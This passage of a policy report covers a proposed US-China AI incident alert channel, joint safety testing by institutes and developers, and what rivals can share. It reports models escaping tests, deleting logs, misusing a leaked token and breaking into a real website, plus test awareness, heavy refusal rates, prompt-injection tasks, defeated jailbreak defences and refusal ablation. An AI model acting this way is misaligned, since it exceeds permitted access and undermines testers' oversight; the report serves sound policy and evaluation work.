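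| Proof that a message is genuine | Cipher tapes delivered through embassies | Contact points registered with the IAEA | Registered offices; the WHO can ask for verification | Not stated |
| First message | Up to the sender | Time, place and nature of the accident | Whatever health information is available | Not stated |
| Deadline | None | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessing the event | Prompt, but no set time |
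| Updates | Up to the sender | "At appropriate intervals" | Continuing, with case numbers and test results | Not stated |
| Confidentiality | Encrypted | The sender can ask for it | The WHO usually keeps early reports from other countries | Not stated |
| Receiver's duties | Deliver the message promptly to the head of government | Respect confidentiality | Justify any serious restrictions on travel or trade | Not stated |
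| Drills | Hourly test messages | IAEA exercises | WHO exercises | Not stated |

### What the announcements leave open

When the United States proposed the channel on 20 September 2026, it described the threshold only as incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The theft of a frontier model would clearly qualify. But if a model broke into a government statistics portal, one state might consider the break-in a threat to national security and the other a nuisance.

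Christopher LaRoche criticised this vagueness in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the two countries share no criteria for when to give notice and no understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement and puts more weight on practice, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

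The channel also has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that gives rivals a clearer view of each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation. The channel could meet that standard without penalties, but only if each side knows what to expect from the other. Unless they have agreed when a warning is due, neither can draw any conclusion from not receiving one.

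### Somebody has to answer

For now, the channel is reportedly only an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff, according to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026). Both men can reach their leaders quickly. But neither man tests AI models or can be on call at all hours, and either could leave office. The 1986 convention and the health regulations both require contact points that are available at all times.

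China has often left American calls unanswered. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional proposals by Elmgren and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites the calls American officials made after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. In February 2023, an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, the American defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart, who declined to get on the line, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

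China's political system makes a quick answer difficult. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. Even when both sides want to talk, the existing phone link between the US and Chinese defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

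A written system avoids part of this problem, because a message can arrive even if nobody is willing to have a conversation. The 1963 hotline used teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, rather than telephones. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that planes from an American aircraft carrier were on their way only to investigate an attack on an American ship. He didn't need the premier to agree to a conversation first. An AI channel could work the same way if duty officers had standing permission to acknowledge a message and pass it to engineers before their leaders had decided what to say.

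The duty officers also need to know that a message is genuine. Voice calls are a poor choice now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. For the 1963 hotline, each government produced tapes for encoding messages and delivered them through its embassy, so a forger would have needed a copy of the tape. A modern version could use digital signatures, with officials exchanging the keys in person. The line should also run separately from ordinary government networks, which an AI model might have hacked. The hotline had a radio link as a backup for its cable, which a Finnish farmer is said to have once ploughed up.

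Elmgren and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge, because the two armed forces tend to stop talking when relations are bad. They suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, America's safety institute. The Chinese counterparts would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline instead, according to AsiaOne. Civilians are the better choice for most incidents, but the armed forces would need to see any message that might stop them from retaliating. The American centre that exchanges nuclear notices with Russia deals with this by having a diplomat as director and a military officer as deputy.

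Companies will also have to take part. The Straits Times article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies private-sector involvement as a missing element. The US government cannot warn China about an escaped model if the developer hasn't told US officials.

### Which incidents justify an alert?

Serious incidents are rare compared with harmless anomalies, so even a good screening system will send mostly false alarms. Nobody has published real figures, but suppose that American developers notice 1,000 anomalies in their models in a year, of which 5 are serious. Their screening catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

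- Real alerts: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 995 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- Total: about 54 alerts, of which 4.5 ÷ 54 ≈ 8% are real

China would receive about one alert a week, and eleven out of twelve would be wrong. After a few months, its duty officers might well stop taking them seriously.

A second check would greatly reduce false alarms. If a team of experts reviewed every flagged anomaly, and passed on 90% of the real incidents but only 10% of the false alarms, China would receive about 9 alerts a year, of which 45% would be real. But the channel would miss almost one serious incident a year, up from one every two years without the review. The review may also be too slow for an incident in which a model is still attacking something.

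Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what the receiver has to do when an alert arrives. Fifty false alarms a year are tolerable if a technician only has to check some logs, but far too many if each one wakes a head of government. It therefore makes sense to have a routine level for uncertain signs and an emergency level for incidents that could look like an attack. Elmgren and Koh propose three levels, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's distinctions between sharing, reporting and response.

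They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and demands an urgent, large-scale response. That definition would keep the number of alerts low, but it might exclude a case where a model enters a foreign server and does no damage, even though the other government could see this as an attack.

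The health regulations offer a more flexible test. For some diseases, such as smallpox, a single case is enough. For most other events, officials ask four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

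If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. The fourth question is about how other governments may react, which matters just as much for AI. An AI version could keep the first two questions, then ask whether the incident affects systems in another country and whether that country's government might interpret it as an attack.

OpenAI's Medicare break-in would have met this test, because it was unexpected and affected another country, even though OpenAI found no harm to patients. The false murder tip from Anthropic's model would not have, because it stayed within the United States and did little damage. Officials could still disagree about words like "serious", but they could practise on past cases until they mostly agreed.

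Governments also need a rule on who should send the alert. Under the health regulations, the country where an outbreak occurs reports it. But a dangerous AI model may come from one country, run in a second and cause harm in a third. Yang points out that in September, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among many models. If a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese model and loses control of it, the model's developer may not know. Brazil's government would be better placed to send the warning, but it wouldn't be part of an alert line between Washington and Beijing.

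An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes the opposite case, in which China learns that a model in a third country is accumulating resources on the stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure, and China and the United States have only minutes to act together. The channel's rules should therefore let each side report dangers that started elsewhere. The health regulations already require countries to tell the WHO within 24 hours if they have evidence, such as a sick traveller or contaminated goods, of a serious risk abroad.

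### How late is too late?

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Countries agreed the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents within five months, but it requires them to give notice "forthwith" and sets no deadline in hours. The convention has not always worked. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, probably from the southern Urals, but Russia denied any accident there.

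The health regulations are more precise because of a similar failure. China's first cases of SARS, a deadly lung disease, appeared in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003. Under the 2005 rules, a country should be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours and must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the event meets the test. Without the 48-hour limit, a country could delay its notice by never finishing its assessment. If the WHO hears about an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government, which must give at least a first reply within 24 hours.

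These limits did not ensure compliance. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice and asked China about it the next day, but China did not answer until 3 January. Still, a deadline at least makes it clear when a reply is late, unlike "forthwith".

An AI channel needs a much shorter deadline for emergencies, perhaps one hour after the government learns of the incident. This deadline would achieve little unless developers also had to tell their own government within hours, instead of the 15 days that California usually allows.

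### One incident, with and without a warning

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing how well a new model can hack. The model escapes its test environment and enters a server that an electricity company in Guangdong, China, uses to plan maintenance. Three hours later, the developer notices and stops the model. The developer tells the US government at hour four, and Washington alerts Beijing at hour five. The messages might contain the following.

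| | First notice | After one day | After three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI model under test in the United States has entered a server in Guangdong, at this network address | It copied maintenance records and tried to enter two other servers, but failed | An hour-by-hour account of its actions |
| Was it deliberate? | Unauthorised; cause under investigation | Nobody has admitted to directing it; investigators are checking for tampering | A flaw in the test environment let it out; no sign of tampering |
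| Is it over? | The developer has stopped the model, but it may have left programs running | It left one program behind; how to find and remove it | No activity for two days |
| What the receiver should do | Disconnect the server and save its logs | Repair the flaw that the model used and check similar servers | Compare logs with the developer's records |
| What is unknown | Whether it reached other systems | Whether it sent the records elsewhere | Whether other models could get out in the same way |
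| Next message | Within six hours | Within two days | A joint review within a month |

The first notice is short and incomplete. Jiang suggests that a government should be able to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. A sender can often choose one of these before it understands the cause. The sender should avoid assurances it may have to withdraw, such as saying that the model took no data. OpenAI waited to contact Australia because it wanted to give a full account, and a format with a space for unknowns would have removed that reason for waiting.

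Beijing would acknowledge the message, warn the electricity company and save the evidence. It would have to share the server's address and the repair instructions with the company, but would not need to publish them. The Traffic Light Protocol's amber label would fit this well.

Now suppose that Washington sends no alert. At hour seven, the electricity company's staff discover an intruder and trace it to computers in the United States. The intruder has deleted some log entries, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did during the attack on Hugging Face. In 2024, American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of entering American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a future conflict. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the United States of doing the same to China.

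They ask Washington for an explanation and hear nothing all day. The American officials may be silent because the developer hasn't told them anything, but to Beijing this looks the same as a government hiding an operation. A denial would be worse, because it would look like a lie once China had traced the intruder to an American company. By evening, China might enter the control systems of American power companies so that it could retaliate if Guangdong lost power. The United States would discover that intrusion without knowing what had prompted it.

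The channel should therefore give each side a right to ask questions and a duty to answer quickly, even if the answer is "We don't know yet, and we are asking our developers." A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent. It allowed either country to request information about an unexplained nuclear incident, and required each to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. This threshold for notification was much clearer than the hotline's "time of emergency".

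### Practice and review

The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline tested it every hour. CeSIA's *Téléphone rouge* recounts that the first message, on 30 August 1963, was the "quick brown fox" sentence. It contains every letter of the alphabet, so it showed whether all the keys worked. An AI channel could be tested with a daily message and, a few times a year, an exercise based on an invented incident like the one in Guangdong. An exercise can reveal that nobody on the night shift is allowed to reply, or that the two sides translate "loss of control" differently.

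In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose combining notification with shared definitions, routine information sharing and a review after each incident. They model this on talks that the American and Chinese armed forces began in 1998 to prevent accidents at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. But political disputes have disrupted the 1998 talks. China cancelled a round in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan.

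Elmgren and Koh likewise want routine exchanges to keep the channel working. Frequent use would also make sending a message less embarrassing. If the line were used only in emergencies, each message would be a political event, and officials might hesitate to send one in a borderline case.

### Could an alert help the other side?

An alert reveals to a rival that a developer has lost control of a model and gives some idea of what the model can do. The sender can reveal less by leaving out the model's name, its test scores and how it escaped, none of which the electricity company needs at first. The sender also gives away little if the rival would probably have found the intruder anyway, because the alert then only adds an explanation.

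The objection is much more persuasive when the other side would never have found out. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes how American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that aircraft were already in the air when a closer review caught the mistake.

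The incident was highly relevant to China, but telling Beijing would have revealed that the United States had secret intelligence about the ship's cargo, so no realistic alert line would have carried the message. The 1986 convention has a similar gap. It requires countries to give notice of accidents at nuclear reactors but lets them decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A US-China channel will probably work best for incidents involving civilian models that cross borders and worst for mistakes inside the armed forces.

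A government could also use the line to deceive. It might attack a power company on purpose and then report that a model had escaped, or send a false warning to make its rival disconnect an important system. But it can already make false excuses in public, so the line adds little to its options. The receiver can protect itself by treating each alert as a claim to check. If Washington says the developer has stopped the model, the receiver can check whether the intrusion has stopped too. An alert should never oblige the receiver to leave an intruder alone, and a third reported accident at a power company should count against the sender.

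Receivers can abuse alerts as well. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly reported a new variant of the Covid virus, later called Omicron, and many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. They did so even though the health regulations require governments to justify such restrictions to the WHO. If China responded to the first American alert by banning the developer's products, the United States might not send a second. The two governments could agree not to punish a company solely because of what an alert revealed, but remain free to act on evidence they had gathered themselves.

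## How do institutes and developers test models together?

In joint testing, several institutes or developers evaluate the same models using agreed methods. Safety institutes have published results from three joint exercises, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models once. However, most government testing of powerful models before release happens under private agreements between a developer and one or two institutes.

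### The international network

Ten members set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes had removed "safety" from their names earlier that year.

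The new name fairly describes the Network's work. Its members try to agree on how to test models, but the Network does not certify models or order developers to fix them. Shared methods matter because two institutes can easily get different results from the same model. For example, one may give the model more attempts at each task or mark the answers more strictly. If their governments then disagree about how dangerous the model is, they can't tell whether the cause is the model or the test. Britain supports the work on shared methods as coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

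### Three joint exercises

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Mid-2025 |
| Who led | United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore, Japan and Britain | Singapore (leaks and fraud) and Britain (cybersecurity) |
| Models tested | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models, with two more as judges |
| Material | Questions on maths, reading and general knowledge | More than 6,000 translated prompts on five kinds of harm | 156 office-style tasks per language and 119 hacking puzzles |
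| Languages | 14, in one of the three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud only |

The three institutes held the first exercise to learn how to run a test together, and their technical staff met every week to compare choices. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* acknowledges that at least two of the three tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

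In the second exercise, institutes tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. Human experts and a second AI model, acting as a judge, both marked the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites the findings that the judge and the experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu, and that safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest. The Network's work therefore reaches developers through guidance on testing for weapons and cyber risks, though the citation doesn't show that any of them changed a model.

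### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

The third exercise focused on agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues published its full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, in January 2026. In the part on leaks and fraud, Singapore's institute gave two agents a series of tasks and simulated tools, such as a fake email program. Model A was a large model whose developer kept the weights private, and Model B was a smaller one that anyone could download. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, and other institutes translated the material into their own languages and marked the results.

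The tasks came in three kinds:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- An honest user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a prompt injection, which is text meant to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It might tell the agent to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the user's task and ignores the injection.
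- An honest user makes a request with a hidden risk, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks the user what to do.

Model A passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. Model B passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. In the second exercise, the best pass rates on conversational tasks were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that models are harder to make safe as agents than in conversation.

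These rates measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused or botched a harmless request. In English, agents failed about 30% of the harmless tasks in this way. So Model A, which averaged 46%, didn't necessarily do something harmful in the other 54% of cases.

Safeguards seemed slightly stronger in English, with an overall pass rate of about 40%, but Model B passed 35% of the tasks in French and only 24% in English. Small differences mean little because, with 156 tasks, a single model's pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once.

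The Canadian team that analysed the Farsi results found that Model B scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. The team thinks the model was worse at following injected instructions in Farsi, rather than more careful. Its tools also failed more often in Farsi, so it left many harmful tasks half finished. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, a risk that a government would miss if it relied on the pass rate alone.

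The institutes also compared two judge models with human markers. Judge C disagreed with the humans on about 23% of tasks on average, and judge D on about 28%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a user's request that an agent move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with humans most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the languages in which a foreign institute would have the most trouble finding people to check the judges' work. An error rate this high can easily hide the differences between languages that the institutes were looking for.

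### Hacking puzzles

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The testers gave two downloadable models, E and F, "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a solver has to find a hidden piece of text, for instance by breaking a code. They used 79 puzzles from a collection called InterCode and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode puzzles and 11% of the Cybench ones. Model F solved about 57% and 8%.

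Those scores are very low by today's standards, but the testers mainly wanted to know how much the settings matter. They changed one setting at a time:

- **Budget:** Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Model E ran out of tokens in 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet doubling its budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped. It was mostly repeating itself. A stronger model might make better use of a large budget, so a low limit could hide what it can do.
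- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on the InterCode puzzles, but its average score fell by 39%. Model F barely changed, perhaps because other settings limited its randomness.
- **Tools:** When the testers took away one of the agents' tools, the agents usually found a way round it. They ran Python programs from the command line, for example, after losing the tool made for Python.
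- **Instructions:** Telling the agents to reason step by step had no significant effect.

Faults in the tests also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Institutes that share only their final scores would probably miss such a mistake, and their governments would underestimate the model.

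Even the written findings contained an error. The detailed results show that higher temperatures hurt Model E, but the list of key findings names Model F. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), repeats the error. Readers can spot it because the institutes published the full data alongside the summary.

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep useful logs. The members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

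### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading rivals, tested each other's models for the first time. OpenAI ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published their findings on 27 August.

OpenAI tested Anthropic's models through the same public interface as ordinary customers, and neither company needed special access to unreleased models (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models to keep them from interfering with the tests, but left the models' safety training in place. Anthropic left out o3-pro because it didn't work with the interface that Anthropic's testing tools support best, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

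OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved best.

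Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that the Claude models were better at subtle sabotage in a test, which is a sign of skill and not necessarily of bad intentions.

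These results are not a fair ranking. OpenAI found some of its trick prompts by attacking its own models and then reused them on Claude, which may have had different weak points. OpenAI's automatic grading also made errors. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI had accounted for these errors.

Anthropic's tests were useful to OpenAI. They mostly confirmed weaknesses that OpenAI was already working on, but they also covered subjects it had not prioritised, such as how models behave when they discover wrongdoing. However, the companies tested models that were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out. The exercise could therefore improve later models, but it came too late to prevent the release of any tested model that proved dangerous.

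The exercise also survived a commercial dispute. Earlier in August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second round, but both have let outsiders check some of their safety work. In October 2025, the non-profit METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It also summarised its advice on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

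Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. The defences were already public, so the researchers could study them together without revealing their employers' secrets.

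### Access before release

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before they came out. The announcement of the agreements left out most of the terms, including whether a developer can stop an institute from publishing a result.

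AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra show how early access can work. The institute had a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model soon afterwards, and AISI's results became public on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's earlier networks contained a deliberate weak point for models to find, but this one did not. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, and the median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

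The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results are therefore good evidence of hacking skill but do not show that a criminal could do the same with the public version.

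AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Irregular, another outside tester, had found more limited abilities. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model could find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

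The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", or AISI's setup error may have affected its results. They could settle this by running the same model on each other's networks with the same settings, as the Network's members did with simpler tests. Until then, a government that has read only one report might reach a different view from one that has read only the other.

AISI published its number of attempts, costs and mistakes, which is more than many developers disclose. But OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra its highest risk rating, so AISI was not contradicting the company that gave it access. An institute would show its independence more clearly if it found a model much more dangerous than the developer claimed and published that finding before the release.

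Some details should stay private even if a developer has no objection. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold details of jailbreaks and test questions about weapons or cyberattacks. Publishing these could help attackers. It could also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on text that includes the answers. The repository planned under the Paris Call will also need to separate what can be published from what should be withheld.

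### When the test does the damage

Switching off safeguards also makes testing more dangerous. On 25 July 2026, AISI began a test in which agents had to break into three simulated networks. AISI gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. They were supposed to attack only the simulation, but AISI had not told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

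OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI later identified 19 cases in which models went too far, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 involving another developer's models. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol found a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, and used it to look for a way into the simulation. It also opened accounts with outside internet services.

AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. Irregular had told OpenAI about a similar problem on 29 July. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that turned out to be a real web address, and had mistakenly connected its test to the internet. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

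OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing, including those on internet access, isolation, passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly testers must report an incident. An access agreement should settle all of these before a test begins. It should also require the tester to warn the owners of any outside system the test affects, since they are not party to the agreement and may not know about the test.

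### Gaps in who and what gets tested

Joint testing also relies on models behaving in tests as they do in ordinary use. In the Network's third exercise, Model A showed signs of noticing the simulation at least twice in English, and Model B at least five times. In one case, an agent made up an identity for a social security application while warning that people should use "such simulations responsibly". Newer models can be more direct. During a safety test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the testers it thought they were testing it.

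A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because the test appears to have no real consequences. Several institutes using the same unrealistic test would get the same misleading result, so their agreement doesn't show that the result is accurate. More realistic tools would help, and so would comparing test results with records of real use, which usually only the developer has.

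Most developers can also decline to take part. OpenAI's models are the only ones with published Zero Energy results, although UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the institute expects to test other developers' models. The EU has more power than Britain to require access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the EU market to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses, but this doesn't guarantee access before release.

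The United States helped to lead the Network's first exercise but did not take part in the second or third, although testers in the third used an American version of Cybench. China has never been a member of the Network. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, so other countries can still test them, but usually only after release. If the United States and China want to compare test results through their AI dialogue, they could start as the Network did, by running a few harmless tests on the same public model and working out why their scores differ.

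## What can rivals share safely, and how could each check the other?

Rivals can fairly safely share basic facts about incidents and general rules for testing, because these reveal little about how to build a stronger model. Detailed test questions, safeguards and training methods reveal much more, and anyone who has a model's weights has the model itself. Even when information is safe to share, each side needs some way to check whether the other is withholding any.

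### What each kind of knowledge gives away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- It could make the most advanced models more capable, wherever they are.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal other national secrets, such as weak points in a power grid.
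- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rate four areas of work for each risk.

| Area | More capable AI | Help for the rival | Other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Written procedures and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
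| Shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and standards for protecting model weights, are the safest to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies. Research on verification is also relatively safe to share because it focuses on checking claims that a developer has already made and rarely uncovers new abilities.

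Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on procedures and verification than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not advise against cooperating on any of the four. Their ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and they compare the risks of cooperation but not the benefits. A written standard may be very safe to negotiate partly because it changes little. The ratings date from April 2025. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so a test hard enough to challenge them may have to include unpublished software flaws.

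The same four risks can help sort the kinds of knowledge that developers and governments might exchange. The list below runs roughly from least to most sensitive.

| Knowledge | What a rival could gain | What might be safe to share |
|---|---|---|
| Incident facts | Hints about what the model can do and which systems are exposed | Time, affected systems, and whether the incident is over |
| Test methods | Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model | Methods for harmless subjects, and ways to isolate a test from the internet |
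| Test results | How far ahead the model is, and where it is weak | Whether the model passed an agreed threshold |
| Safeguards | Ways to get round them | The general design, without the known gaps |
| Interpretability findings | Ways to remove safeguards or improve a model | Research on models that are already public |
| Training methods | A more capable model | Narrow fixes for a specific fault |
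| Model weights | The model itself | Weights that are already public |

Safety research sometimes also improves performance. Developers first used human feedback in training partly to make models follow people's wishes, but it also made the models far more useful. Testers found that telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A developer that shares its best testing technique may therefore help a rival improve its products.

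Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also weaken safety. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that they could make 13 public chat models stop refusing harmful requests by blocking a single pattern in each model's internal activity. The finding helps developers understand why safeguards are fragile, but anyone who has a model's weights can use it to switch the safeguards off.

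Some safeguards are worth sharing even with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries gained if neither set off a bomb by accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way to shut down a runaway AI agent might be a modern equivalent, provided it didn't also show the rival how to shut down agents that were working properly.

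### When a warning is dangerous

Suppose an institute writes 200 questions to test whether a model can help someone make a virus more contagious. The questions show which steps experts consider hardest, and the answer key explains how to do them. If the model does well, the record of the test contains its correct answers and the prompts that produced them. Even from the score alone, a criminal could learn which model to use. Bucknall and colleagues add that anyone who wants a model with a dangerous ability can use a numerical test of that ability to measure progress.

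A detailed flaw report, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak, is also dangerous until the developer fixes the model. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the developer can release a fixed version but can't recall the old copies.

Redaction means removing the details that would help an attacker and keeping the ones that defenders need. The Frontier Model Forum has issued a brief on reporting tiers for biological tests. For the virus test, the institute could withhold the questions and report that the model matched experts on growing the virus but not on altering it. But a rival that sees only the redacted result can't check it.

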